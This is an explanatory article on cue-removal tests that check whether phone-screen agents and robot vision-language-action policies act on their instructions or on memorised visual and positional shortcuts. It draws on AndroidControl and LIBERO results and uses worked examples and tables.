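# Cue-removal tests: do vision-language agents act on their instructions or on memorised visual patterns?

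## What vision-language agents receive, and why a high score does not show that they read it

A vision-language agent is an AI model that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs an action. Most research concerns two kinds. Screen agents, which many papers call GUI (graphical user interface) agents, operate a phone, browser or desktop computer from screenshots. Robot policies turn camera images into the movements of a robot, usually an arm. Current ones are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

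Developers rate both kinds by how often they complete the instructed task. In a familiar setting, however, the image alone is often enough to predict the right action, so an agent could score well while making little or no use of the instruction. Nobody would notice until a user asked for something unusual. Cue-removal tests are meant to detect this problem beforehand. A cue is any part of the input that could indicate what to do, such as a verb, an object's name or a button. The researcher removes or alters one cue, keeps the rest of the input fixed, and compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour on the original input.

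### A phone agent and a robot arm

Suppose a phone user writes "Launch the Amazon app, search for India gate basmati rice" and asks for 5 kg of it in the shopping cart. The request comes from AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks that Li, Bishop and colleagues recorded and released with *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024). The whole request is the goal. No single action achieves it, so the agent works in steps. At each step, it outputs one action, the phone carries it out, and the agent receives the new screen.

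At each step the model typically gets a screenshot, the goal and a list of its previous actions, as in the prompts printed in full in *Video2GUI* (2026). In some tests it also gets an atomic instruction, which states only the next step, such as "Click the search bar". AndroidControl has these because its annotators typed a short description of each action before they took it. Li and colleagues call the goal a high-level instruction and the atomic instruction a low-level one, while *T2T Technical Report* (2026) calls them "task goal" and "step instruction". In both works the low-level setting also includes the goal. Deleting the atomic instruction from such an input therefore leaves the goal and the action history, which may still indicate the next step.

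The agent outputs an action type and, for most types, an argument. For the goal "search for lord of the rings", Li and colleagues give the correct output as a click at x = 539, y = 2078, the centre of a search bar at the bottom of the screen. Here "click" is the type and the position is the argument. The argument is a text for typing, a direction for scrolling, and the app's name for opening an app. Going back, going to the home screen and waiting take no argument. Li and colleagues' own agent received a text list of the elements on the screen instead of the image. AndroidControl also stores the screenshots, and later agents mostly use those.

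*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm has some groceries and a basket in front of it, and the instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket. At each step, the policy receives camera images, the instruction, and readings of the robot's joints and gripper, and it outputs a small movement of the end of the arm as a few continuous numbers. An episode lasts up to 600 steps in the original evaluation. The policy gets one instruction sentence for the whole episode, so there is no separate atomic instruction to remove. There is also no action type to check, so a researcher has to look at where the arm went to learn which item the policy was going for.

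### Learning from demonstrations, and the scores

Both kinds of agent learn largely by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the method Liu and colleagues use, training compares the model's output at each recorded moment with what the human demonstrator did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations per task, which experts recorded by steering the simulated arm by hand. Screen agents often go through more stages. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study that removes cues from screen agents' inputs, describes the usual sequence as further pretraining to improve perception, then imitation of recorded behaviour, then reinforcement learning, though many agents skip one or two of these. Because imitation training scores only the match with the demonstrated action, the loss is the same whether the model reached that match through the words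 or the picture.

Studies of screen agents often report three measures. Action-type accuracy is the share of steps at which the model outputs the right type of action, regardless of the argument. The step success rate counts a step only if both the type and the argument are right. The task success rate is the share of whole tasks that the agent completes. These scores can differ widely. About half of the steps in AndroidControl's test set are clicks, according to counts by Cheng and colleagues, so a program that always output "click" would get about half of the types right without any input. Small error rates also add up over a task. Li and colleagues calculate that if errors at different steps are independent, an agent needs 99% accuracy per step to finish 95% of five-step tasks.

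Studies also differ in what they count as a correct click. Li and colleagues require the click to fall inside the target element. Cheng and colleagues accept a click within 14% of the target position on a normalised screen, which is lenient when buttons are close together. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) therefore lists the input, matching rule and test split next to every AndroidControl score it compares. Step success rates from different papers may not measure quite the same thing, which is one reason to compare an agent with itself.

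AndroidControl contains 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps, averaging 5.5 steps each, and its test set has separate parts for apps, tasks and app categories absent from the training data. The screens are recordings, so at each step the model sees the screen the human annotator reached, even if its own previous answer would have led elsewhere. The score gives no credit for a different route to the same goal. Live tests such as AndroidWorld avoid these limitations by having the agent operate running apps, up to a maximum number of steps. *Imagine to Act* (2026) reports both task success on AndroidWorld and step scores on recorded screens.

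LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks, was built to study how robots learn one task after another. Most later papers use it as an ordinary test of skill, on four suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm has to put one of two bowls on a plate, and the bowls differ only in position. Each task in LIBERO-Object names a different item to pick up and put down. LIBERO-Goal tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-Long has longer tasks of mixed kinds. The simulator checks success through conditions on the final state, such as "the bowl is in the drawer", and ends the episode when all of them hold. *ActionCache* (2026), an example of current practice, averages over 500 episodes per suite.

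Scores on LIBERO and AndroidControl are now high. Six open robot models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) average between 96.5% and 98.1% on LIBERO. On AndroidControl with atomic instructions, the model in *T2T Technical Report* gets the action type right on 91.8% of steps and the whole step right on 80.4%, without training on AndroidControl examples.

### When the scene already settles the task

How much the instruction contributes to such scores depends on what else in the input identifies the task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how robot data is collected. An operator repeats one task in one fixed scene, so a cabinet in the picture nearly always goes with the instruction "open the cabinet". According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), each of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Object has its own set of distractor objects,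 so an agent that has learned the sets can tell from the picture which item it should fetch.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on the four LIBERO suites without instructions. On LIBERO-Object it succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, against 98.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves ten tasks, it succeeded in only 9.8%, against 97.4% with instructions. A policy that guessed which of the ten tasks to do and then carried it out well would score about the same.

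A short piece of information theory accounts for the contrast. Write v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known, and I(a; ℓ | v) is the information that the instruction adds about the action on top of the image. Then

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

Once the image v is known, the instruction ℓ can add no more information about the action than H(ℓ | v), the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If every scene goes with exactly one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and the instruction adds nothing. If ten instructions are equally frequent for one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a policy without the words has to guess which instruction was given. *APT* (2026) extends the argument to training: if H(ℓ | v) is at most some small ε, the best loss an image-only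 policy can reach exceeds the full policy's best loss by at most ε.

So the model gains almost nothing in training from using the words. *APT* argues that it will therefore tend to ignore them, since a policy that depends on the image alone is simpler and gradient descent is biased towards it. This is plausible, but it does not follow from the bound. When two cues carry the same information, a model could come to depend on either or both. The result of Lian and colleagues has the same limit. The success of their image-only policy proves that LIBERO-Object can be solved without instructions, but that policy was a separate model, so what an ordinary policy does with its instruction has to be tested on the ordinary policy itself.

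Phone screens are less closely tied to specific tasks than LIBERO's scenes. One app serves many purposes, and AndroidControl has over 14,000 different task descriptions. Still, a screen in the middle of a task can considerably narrow the likely next actions. If the keyboard is open and the cursor is in an empty search field, the next action is probably to type, especially if the history ends with a click on "Search". But the agent needs the goal to know what to type.

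### The same screen with and without the instruction

The simplest paired test runs the agent twice, once with the instruction and once without it. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with robot policies by replacing the instruction with an empty value and leaving the scene unchanged. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark also includes nonsensical instructions and instructions that ask for something else. Because both runs use the same scene or screen, differences in difficulty between screens don't affect the comparison. The usual summary is the score drop, ΔP, which is accuracy on the original inputs minus accuracy on the altered ones. Because ΔP is an average, five steps that become wrong and five that become right cancel out, so it is worth looking at the individual pairs.

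Removing an instruction gives a less ambiguous result than rewording it. Fei and colleagues point out that a policy whose score survives a rewording may have understood the new sentence, matched a few keywords, or made no use of language at all. With an empty instruction, the policy has nothing to understand or match, so a score that still holds up must rest on the remaining input.

For a single step or episode, the simplest result is that the agent acts correctly both with and without the instruction. The rest of the input was then enough for it to choose the right action. This does not show that the agent ignores the instruction, since a person who knows the way can also arrive without directions and may still follow directions to somewhere else. The only way to find out is to give the agent an instruction that makes a different action correct.

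If an agent succeeds with the instruction and fails without it, the instruction mattered in some way, but perhaps not because of its meaning. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with labels of the form "Task 5" and found no significant difference in how well their policy learned. A label is enough to tell ten tasks apart. The words may also trigger a learned movement regardless of where the object is now, a pattern that *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes in robot policies. Or the agent may fail because its training never included an empty instruction field.

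Pairs in which the agent fails both times provide little evidence, because the step may be too hard for it. Cheng and colleagues therefore run most of their tests only on steps that the agent gets right with the full input.

None of these readings is safe unless the researcher knows how far the remaining input determines the action. In a LIBERO-Goal scene with a blank instruction, ten actions are equally reasonable but the simulator accepts only one, so even a perfect policy would fail about nine times in ten. A policy that follows instructions should therefore show a large drop there. The same policy might lose nothing on LIBERO-Object. For a phone agent, the researcher also has to track which text was removed. An agent that loses its atomic instruction but keeps the goal "search for lord of the rings" and a history ending in the search field can still work out what to type, and it would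 be using language to do so.

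## Instruction use, visual memory and the explanations that lie between them

Suppose a phone shows a shopping cart with a "Confirm" button at the bottom right. The user has asked the agent to confirm the order, and the agent clicks the button. The click is correct, but several processes could have led to it, and on other screens they would lead to different clicks.

### Five explanations for one click

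Grounded use is what the user hopes for. The agent works out what the instruction refers to, finds it in the current image and acts on it there. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write this for robot policies as

π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))).

Here s is the scene as the cameras show it, r(ℓ) is the target the instruction ℓ refers to, and g locates that target in the scene. The action changes if the target moves or if the instruction names a different target.

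A scene shortcut means that the agent does what was usual in this scene, whatever the instruction says. Perhaps a click on "Confirm" nearly always followed the cart screen in training. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o).

The first factor is how likely the action is given the image o alone, and the second is how well the instruction fits that action. In a scene shortcut, the second factor has too little influence to override the first. When the user asks for the usual task, both factors favour the same action, so the shortcut causes no error.

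An agent using an instruction shortcut recalls a learned movement or location from the words, whatever the current image shows. Chen and colleagues model this as π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the training instruction that most resembles the current one in the policy's internal representation. The policy then repeats the behaviour paired with that instruction in training. Such an agent does respond to language, so blanking the instruction would lower its score. *APT* summarises several robot benchmarks by saying that most policies use instructions as task labels, without grounding what the instructions describe.

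A positional prior is an expectation about where a certain kind of control sits. Cheng and colleagues give the example that confirm buttons usually appear at the bottom right. Unlike a scene shortcut, a positional prior works on unfamiliar screens if the app follows the same design conventions. It can also combine with the instruction, since the word "confirm" may determine which kind of button the agent expects.

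Finally, the agent may draw a sound inference from visible context. For example, an open keyboard and an empty search field suggest typing, even to a person who has never seen the app.

Sound inference and the scene shortcut are easy to confuse, because both lead from the image to an action without the instruction. An agent that infers it should type because the keyboard is open should stop when the keyboard closes. An agent with a scene shortcut may go on typing because the rest of the screen still looks familiar. Cheng and colleagues don't make this distinction. They attribute a "visual shortcut" to an agent that still chooses the right action from the current screen alone, which would include an agent that waits because it sees a loading symbol. Their "action shortcut" is the reverse case, in which the atomic instruction alone is enough. That would include an agent that is told "Press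 the back button" and does so without consulting the screen, even though it is following its instruction.

### Which of these are memory

It is better to reserve the term "visual memory" for a learned link from the look of a screen or scene to an action. Everything a trained model does depends on its weights, even recognising a button, so if every learned link between input and action counted as memory, grounded use would count too and the term would be useless. The scene shortcut is the clearest case of visual memory. A positional prior is a weaker case because it links an action to a type of screen and holds across many apps. The instruction shortcut is also memory, but it isn't visual because words trigger it. Sound inference uses general knowledge about interfaces, and calling it memory would be misleading.

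None of this means that the agent recalls a particular screenshot or demonstration. That is a stronger claim, and research on language models has worked out how to test it. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The sentence may well be in the training data, but John Doe is such a common placeholder name that the model could produce it anyway. A stricter measure, which they take from earlier work, is counterfactual memorisation:

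mem(x) = (expected accuracy on x after training with x) − (expected accuracy on x after training without x).

If accuracy is high in both cases, the model did not need x. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) similarly distinguishes unintended memorisation of a single sample from generalisation.

Measuring mem(x) directly requires retraining, so Tiwari and colleagues trained a separate baseline model for each of 50 short passages. Their substitute, which takes less compute, compares how likely a text is after its own opening with how likely it is after many other openings sampled from the training data. With the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the usual criterion were merely common. An equivalent test for a screen agent would check whether it clicks the same spot on many unrelated screens. If it does, the click is a general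 habit and gives no reason to think that the agent recalled any one screen.

Robots do provide a case of recall in the strong sense. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. They then put the cup between those positions. A policy that generalised would have moved along a path between the demonstrated ones. This one closely reproduced one of the four nearest demonstrations. To measure this, He and colleagues use the score

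S = 1 − d(new path, nearest demonstration) / d(nearest, second-nearest demonstration),

where d is the average distance between two paths. S is 1 for an exact replay and 0.5 for a path halfway between two demonstrations. It stayed close to 1 in the reported tests, and the policy still replayed a training movement when the cameras showed pictures of a cat or a dog. However, it was a small policy without any language input, and He and colleagues expect that larger data sets may lead to real generalisation. The result shows that such recall happens and how to detect it. Whether a large vision-language agent does the same is a separate question.

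### Three hard cases

If a login page has the name and password filled in and "Log in" is its only button, all five explanations predict that an agent told to click the button will do so. They predict the same click when the instruction is missing, because there is nothing else to press, so an unchanged score on this page is not evidence of memory. Moving the button to an unusual place would expose an agent that aims at a remembered position, but it wouldn't separate grounded use from sound inference. Separating those requires an instruction to do something else, such as going back to the previous screen, which a phone agent can always do, even on a page with one button. If the agent is told to go back and logs in instead, it has acted on the page rather than the instruction.

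In the next case, an agent has to enter a 5 on a number pad where the 5 is greyed out too heavily to read, and it taps the right place. It may have learned where the 5 usually is, or it may have seen a gap between the 4 and the 6. Cheng and colleagues hide or erase the target in some of their tests, and they interpret a small drop in score as a sign that the agent works mainly by memory retrieval. That conclusion would be unsafe here, because the neighbouring keys are still visible and a careful person would tap the same place. A better test moves the whole pad up by one row, so that the neighbouring keys show the 5 is no longer in its usual position. Grey also often means that a control is disabled, in which case the correct action may be to fill in a missing field first. An agent can know where a button is without noticing that it doesn't work, so it makes sense to score the two separately.

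In the last case, the instruction names an object that is no longer where it was in training. An agent that grounds the instruction goes to the object's new position, while one that uses the instruction as a shortcut goes to the old one. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this on π0.5, a widely used robot model, with tasks from LIBERO-Object. They left the instruction unchanged, swapped the named object with another, and then shifted the object now at the usual pick-up spot by 10 cm. In all nine trials, the arm went for this wrong object and adjusted correctly for the shift.

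The policy used the cameras to guide the gripper to the wrong target, so it was neither finding the object by its name nor replaying a fixed movement. The definition of an instruction shortcut therefore has to allow for the possibility that the words trigger a rough location and a kind of movement, while visual feedback determines the details. The nine trials also do not show whether the words triggered anything at all. The instruction and the set of objects both matched the training task, so either could have determined the location. Separating their effects requires a scene that serves several tasks, such as the one in LIBERO-Goal, where Chen and colleagues found that changed instructions often triggered a different familiar task.

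### Why the training data can fit all of them

Chen and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the demonstrations. Let T be the task. In the LIBERO training data,

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0 and H(T | s) ≈ 0.

The instruction alone nearly always identifies the task, and so does the scene alone, except in LIBERO-Goal. The earlier bound on I(a; ℓ | v) covered only how much the instruction adds to what the image shows about the action. The image also adds little to the instruction, provided that all demonstrations of a task follow much the same movement. Chen and colleagues state this condition, and the argument needs it because an instruction can identify the task and still not determine where the arm should go.

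The consequence for training is easiest to see in flow matching, the method behind π0.5. The policy starts from random noise a₀ and learns which direction leads from there to the demonstrated movement a. With a squared loss, the best possible prediction is an average,

v*(aₜ, t | s, ℓ) = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ],

where aₜ is a mixture of noise and movement at time t. If k(ℓ) already nearly determines a, then replacing s and ℓ by k(ℓ) hardly changes the average, and a policy that chooses its movement from the words alone gets nearly the lowest possible loss. The counterpart for policies that use only the image is the bound on their loss described earlier, which *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also derives.

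The link between scene and instruction is weaker in more varied data. Lian and colleagues trained one model with instructions and one without on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of robot demonstrations. The training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. They call these values comparable, but the loss was more than a third lower with instructions, so the instructions evidently carried some information.

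In a toy data set, a robot arm faces a can of soup and a carton of milk on a coloured cloth. In the first four demonstrations, the cloth is always blue when the request is for soup and green when it is for milk. Three rules fit these demonstrations equally well. The grounded rule is to find the named item and reach for it. The cloth rule is to reach left on blue and right on green. The word rule is to reach left for "soup" and right for "milk".

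| Demonstration | Request | Cloth | Soup is | Milk is | Correct reach | Cloth rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup | blue | left | right | left | left | left |
| 2 | soup | blue | left | right | left | left | left |
| 3 | milk | green | left | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | milk | green | left | right | right | right | right |
| 5 (added) | milk | blue | left | right | right | **left** | right |
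| 6 (added) | soup | blue | right | left | right | **left** | **left** |

With only the first four, H(T) is 1 bit because the two tasks are equally frequent, and H(T | ℓ) and H(T | s) are both zero. All three rules fit every demonstration, and adding more copies of the same demonstrations would not change that.

Suppose the researcher adds demonstration 5, a request for milk on the blue cloth. The image is the same as in demonstration 1 but the correct action differs, so no rule that uses only the image can fit both, and H(T | s) rises to 0.55 bits. The word rule still fits every demonstration.

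Adding demonstration 6 instead, in which the two items are swapped, refutes the word rule because the same request now requires a different movement. H(T | ℓ) stays at zero, since the words still identify the task, but H(a | ℓ), the uncertainty about the action once the words are known, rises from zero to 0.55 bits. Demonstration 6 also contradicts the simple cloth rule, but a more detailed image rule, "on blue, reach for wherever the soup is", still fits the demonstrations without using the request. Both additions are therefore needed to exclude every rule based on a single cue.

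Even then, a table listing the action for each combination of request and scene would fit all six. Such a table exists for any finite data set without contradictions, so a good fit to the training data can't establish grounded use. The evidence has to come from a new combination, such as a request for milk when the cloth is green and the items are swapped.

The change must also be visible in the camera image. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the LIBERO-Object scenes from front to back, the required movement changed but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image. Training on these pairs cut success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. When the scenes were mirrored from left to right instead, success was 93%. The toy robot would have an equivalent problem if its camera were too blurred to distinguish soup from milk, because the same input would then have two different correct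 actions.

Chen and colleagues compared two sets of 400 demonstrations on a real robot arm. The policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. The policy trained on 100 demonstrations in each of four layouts, where the same instruction required different reaches, succeeded in 30 of 40. We would expect this result from the entropy argument, though more varied positions may also have helped the policy in other ways.

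### Removing the layout step by step

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) gradually removed the link between objects and places. A simulated robot arm is instructed to grasp one of five objects in front of it: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug or a marker. At the first level, each object stays within its own small region. The regions then grow until, at the last level, every object can be anywhere on a 35 × 50 cm surface. The arm has to learn the same movement at every level.

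Emukpere and colleagues recorded three measures over 100 episodes per level. "Success" means the arm was holding the instructed object at the end of the episode. "Grasp-anything" means it grasped some object at some point, and "reach" means the gripper ended within 5 cm of the instructed object. The results below are for SmolVLA, a compact model with 450 million parameters.

| Placement of each object | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
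|---|---|---|---|
| Region of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Region of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Region of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

More training data helped little. Five times as many demonstrations raised success with the largest regions from 41% to 48%. With free placement, success stayed at 1% even with ten times as many demonstrations, and the much larger π0.5 model reached only 6%.

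Emukpere and colleagues trained a new policy at every level, so the difference between 90% and 2% doesn't show that the policy at the first level had memorised the layout, or that 88 of its 90 points were due to memory. The policy that scored 2% never had a regular layout to learn from. Its score shows how hard the task is without one, and the policy that scored 90% may have worked quite differently.

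Much of the failure must lie in locating or gripping objects at all, not just in choosing the wrong one. Emukpere and colleagues argue that the policies keep their grasping skill and lose the ability to select the instructed target. However, an arm that reliably grasped the wrong object would have a high grasp-anything score, and this score was 12% with free placement. SmolVLA also succeeded in only 15% of episodes with a single object on the table, where there was nothing to select.

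At the middle levels, SmolVLA ended within 5 cm of the object in every episode. If objects are spread evenly over a region of 12 × 16 cm, an arm that always went to the region's centre would end that close in about 41% of episodes. SmolVLA must therefore have used the image to find the object within the region, much as π0.5 followed the shifted object in the trials of Chen and colleagues.

A further test by Emukpere and colleagues provides better evidence about memory because it compares one policy with itself. They used the small regions again, but placed each object in only three of the five during training. When objects were in their training regions, SmolVLA reached the instructed object in 100% of episodes and succeeded in 44%. When the same objects were in their two held-out regions, it reached the instructed object in 2% and succeeded in 0%. SmolVLA had seen every object and every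 region in training, so grounded use of the instructions should have carried over to the new pairings.

This result probably arose because the policy had learned which places go with each word and used the image to choose among them. A pure scene shortcut can't explain it, because the policy needed the instruction to pick out the right one of five objects on the familiar pairings. A fixed link from each word to one place can't explain it either, because each object had three possible regions. Applying a regularity of the training set where it no longer held would be memory in the broad sense. Testing whether the policy also recalled individual demonstrations would require comparing the arm's paths with the nearest training paths, as He and colleagues did for their cup.

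## Removing, corrupting, replacing and opposing a cue: what each comparison measures

Emukpere and colleagues learned more from the held-out placements than from the ordinary score, because an agent that grounds its instructions would move differently there from one that has learned to link words with places. A cue-removal test deliberately creates a situation where the two would differ, and how much it reveals depends on what the researcher does to the cue.

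Suppose a photo app has two screens. The editor has a "Save" button at the bottom and a "Share" button in the middle. The viewer has "Share" at the top and "Save" in the middle. In the training data, users in the editor always ask the agent to save the photo, and users in the viewer always ask it to share the photo. Every tap in the training data is therefore at the bottom of the editor or the top of the viewer.

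### Four ways to alter a cue

Grounded use, the scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut all lead to a tap at the bottom when the agent is in the editor and the instruction is "Save the photo". The researcher can then delete the instruction, turn it into nonsense, replace it with another valid one, or set two cues against each other.

| Change in the editor | Grounded use | Scene shortcut | Instruction shortcut |
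|---|---|---|---|
| None: "Save the photo" | bottom | bottom | bottom |
| Delete: no instruction | has to guess | bottom | no clear prediction |
| Nonsense: "Plim the vorn" | has to guess | bottom | bottom or top |
| Replace: "Share the photo" | middle | bottom | top |
| Conflict: "Save the photo", but the two buttons have swapped labels | middle | bottom | bottom |

After a deletion, an agent with a scene shortcut still taps "Save", so its score doesn't drop. Grounded use and an instruction shortcut both predict a lower score, so deletion can't distinguish between them.

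A nonsensical instruction also removes the meaning but keeps the text field filled, which helps because an agent may never have seen an empty field in training. If the score falls with an empty instruction but not with a nonsensical one, the missing meaning can't explain the fall. However, nonsense may still trigger a learned action in an agent with an instruction shortcut. In the formula of Chen and colleagues, k(ℓ) selects the training instruction most similar to the current one, so even nonsense gets a match. "Plim the vorn" could therefore trigger a tap at the top of the editor, where there is no button.

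Replacement is the only one of the four changes for which all three explanations predict different taps. It is also harder to set up, because the new instruction has to be possible on the same screen. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated replacement for models that judge pairs of inputs, such as two sentences. They replaced one sentence with a random one from another example and counted how often the model changed its answer. Two random sentences are nearly always unrelated, so "unrelated" becomes the right answer. A manual check confirmed such assumptions in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set. A random instruction is less useful for testing a screen agent because it may have no correct tap, as with "Book a table for two" in a photo editor.

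In a conflict, two cues that normally agree indicate different actions. When the buttons swap labels, the word "Save" is in the middle, while the usual place for saving is still at the bottom. A tap in the middle means that the agent followed the label rather than the position. Both shortcuts predict a tap at the bottom, so this conflict can reveal a problem but not which shortcut caused it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the method to AI judges that look for the error in a record of an agent's work. It moves one cue within the record and leaves the error where it was, so that any change in the answer comes from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it. The photo agent would do this if it tapped neither button when the label and the position disagreed.

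Some conflicts between cues have no right answer. If the goal is "Save the photo" and the atomic instruction is "Tap Share", the agent's choice shows which text it prioritises. Either choice is an error only if the agent could have known a rule about which text to follow. The same applies when a screenshot disagrees with the text list of its elements.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the score drop

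Deleting a cue tests whether performance falls without it (necessity), while deleting everything else tests whether performance survives on that cue alone (sufficiency). Cheng and colleagues test sufficiency when they keep only the screen or only the atomic instruction.

A cue can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the photo agent succeeds on 95% of steps when given both the goal "Save the photo" and the atomic instruction "Tap Save", 95% with either one alone, and 20% with neither. A researcher who only deleted each text separately would see no drop in success and might conclude that the agent doesn't use language, although deleting both lowers success by 75 percentage points. Cues that can substitute for each other therefore have to be removed together as well as separately.

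To tap "Share" on an unfamiliar screen, an agent needs the instruction to know which button to tap and the image to know where it is. Removing either one could eliminate nearly the whole score. The two drops can therefore add up to more than 100 points, so they don't divide the agent's success into a share due to language and a share due to vision.

Cheng and colleagues define the score drop as

ΔP = E[Acc(π(s, g)) − Acc(π(P(s), g))].

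Here π is the agent, s the screen, g the text it receives, and P the alteration. Acc is 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over all test steps. When the researcher alters the text instead of the screen, P applies to g. The formula is the same for every operation, but what the result means depends on the operation. Cheng and colleagues take a small drop in accuracy as a sign of memory after hiding the target, but as a sign of reasoning after cropping the screen to the quarter that contains the target.

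When an instruction is replaced, the meaning of the accuracy score also depends on which answer counts as correct. Suppose "Share the photo" replaces "Save the photo" and the agent always follows the new instruction. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% if scored against the old answer, but stays at 100% if scored against the new one. The large drop in the first case therefore reflects correct behaviour. An agent that relies on the scene instead shows the reverse pattern. Fang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting two outcomes for each new instruction. An outcome is "faithful" if the robot does what the new instruction asks, and "biased" if it carries out the task that belonged to the scene in training. Counting both also shows how often the robot does neither.

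### Whether the right action changes

Chen and colleagues classify changes by two indicators, each of which is 0 or 1:

Δk = 1[k(ℓ′) ≠ k(ℓ)] and Δa = 1[a*(s′, ℓ′) ≠ a*(s, ℓ)].

The primes mark the altered scene and instruction. Δk is 1 if an agent with an instruction shortcut would now recall a different task. Δa is 1 if the task now requires a different action. The required action, a*, includes the target, the goal and their location, but not small variations in movement. A nuisance change has Δa = 0 and a counterfactual change has Δa = 1.

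The table shows how this applies to the photo app and adds results for the corresponding changes in LIBERO-Goal. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 and a second robot model, GR00T-N1.7, there in 500 episodes per condition. With no changes, π0.5 succeeded in 96.4% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 94.2%.

| Change | Example in the photo app | Δk | Δa | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | "Store the photo" | 0 | 0 | 94.6% | 93.8% |
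| New appearance | The buttons have another colour | 0 | 0 | 88.8% | 76.0% |
| Swapped positions | "Save" and "Share" change places | 0 | 1 | 34.2% | 2.2% |
| New task | "Share the photo" in the editor | 0 or 1 | 1 | 21.2% | 10.0% |

π0.5's average score over the four changes would be about 60%, which doesn't represent its performance on any one of them. It does well when the familiar action is still right and badly when it isn't. An agent that repeats a familiar action can therefore get a high robustness score if most of the changes in the test are nuisance changes, which leave that action correct.

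A failure under a nuisance change, which leaves the required action the same, needs another explanation. In LIBERO-Long, for example, changing the objects' appearance lowered π0.5's success rate from 91.8% to 66.8%. The model may have failed to recognise or grip the objects.

Chen and colleagues' table has no row for Δk = 1 and Δa = 0, where the recalled task changes but the right action stays the same. In the editor, an example would be "Send the photo to my album", which means saving but may resemble the training instruction for sharing more closely than the one for saving. A grounded agent would still tap "Save", while one using an instruction shortcut would aim for the top of the screen. Results on rewordings could therefore depend on how closely the new sentence resembles the instruction for another task.

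Δa follows from the task definition. Δk depends on which instructions the agent treats as similar, so a researcher has to infer it, for instance from which wrong action the agent takes.

### Two screens and two instructions

An agent could fail on a single replaced instruction for reasons specific to that instruction, such as trouble with the "Share" icon. Testing both instructions on both screens guards against this, because each instruction then appears on a screen where it was usual in training and on one where it wasn't.

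| Screen | "Save the photo" | "Share the photo" |
|---|---|---|
| Editor ("Save" at the bottom, "Share" in the middle) | All three explanations: bottom | Grounded: middle. Scene shortcut: bottom. Instruction shortcut: top |
| Viewer ("Share" at the top, "Save" in the middle) | Grounded: middle. Scene shortcut: top. Instruction shortcut: bottom | All three explanations: top |

The familiar combinations show that the agent can read both screens and make both taps. The two new combinations provide the evidence about grounding, because an agent using either shortcut always gets them wrong. That agent would still average 50% over all four combinations, so each combination needs a separate score.

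The cells in a row have the same screen but different instructions, so an agent with a scene shortcut taps the same place in both. The cells in a column have the same instruction but different screens, so an agent with an instruction shortcut taps the same place in both. A grounded agent changes its tap in both comparisons, but an agent that responds to words and images and still chooses wrongly might do so too. A researcher therefore has to check where the tap landed in the new combinations.

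Each explanation predicts taps in a different place, so the results can also show a mixture. If 60 of 100 taps in the new combinations land in the middle, 30 at the usual place for the screen and 10 at the usual place for the words, the agent mostly finds the right button, and most of its errors come from relying on the screen. An agent that tapped one of the two visible buttons at random would produce about 50 taps in the middle and 50 at the screen's usual place, so the baseline for the share of taps in the middle is 50%.

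The design works only under three conditions. The new combinations must be absent from training, or the agent could have learned all four cells one by one. Both instructions must be possible on both screens. The usual places must also differ, because if "Share" were at the bottom of the viewer, both shortcuts would predict a tap at the bottom in the new combinations. The ordinary LIBERO-Goal test has ten columns but only one row, because it uses a single arrangement of objects. It can show that a policy distinguishes the instructions, but testing whether the policy also finds the objects by their names requires moving them.

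### Counting the pairs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 180 of 200 items with the instruction and on 170 of the same items without it.

| | Success without instruction | Failure without instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with instruction | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Failure with instruction | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The agent lost 18 items and gained 8, so ΔP = (18 − 8)/200 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. But the outcome changed on 26 of the 200 items (13%), so *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports losses as well as gains.

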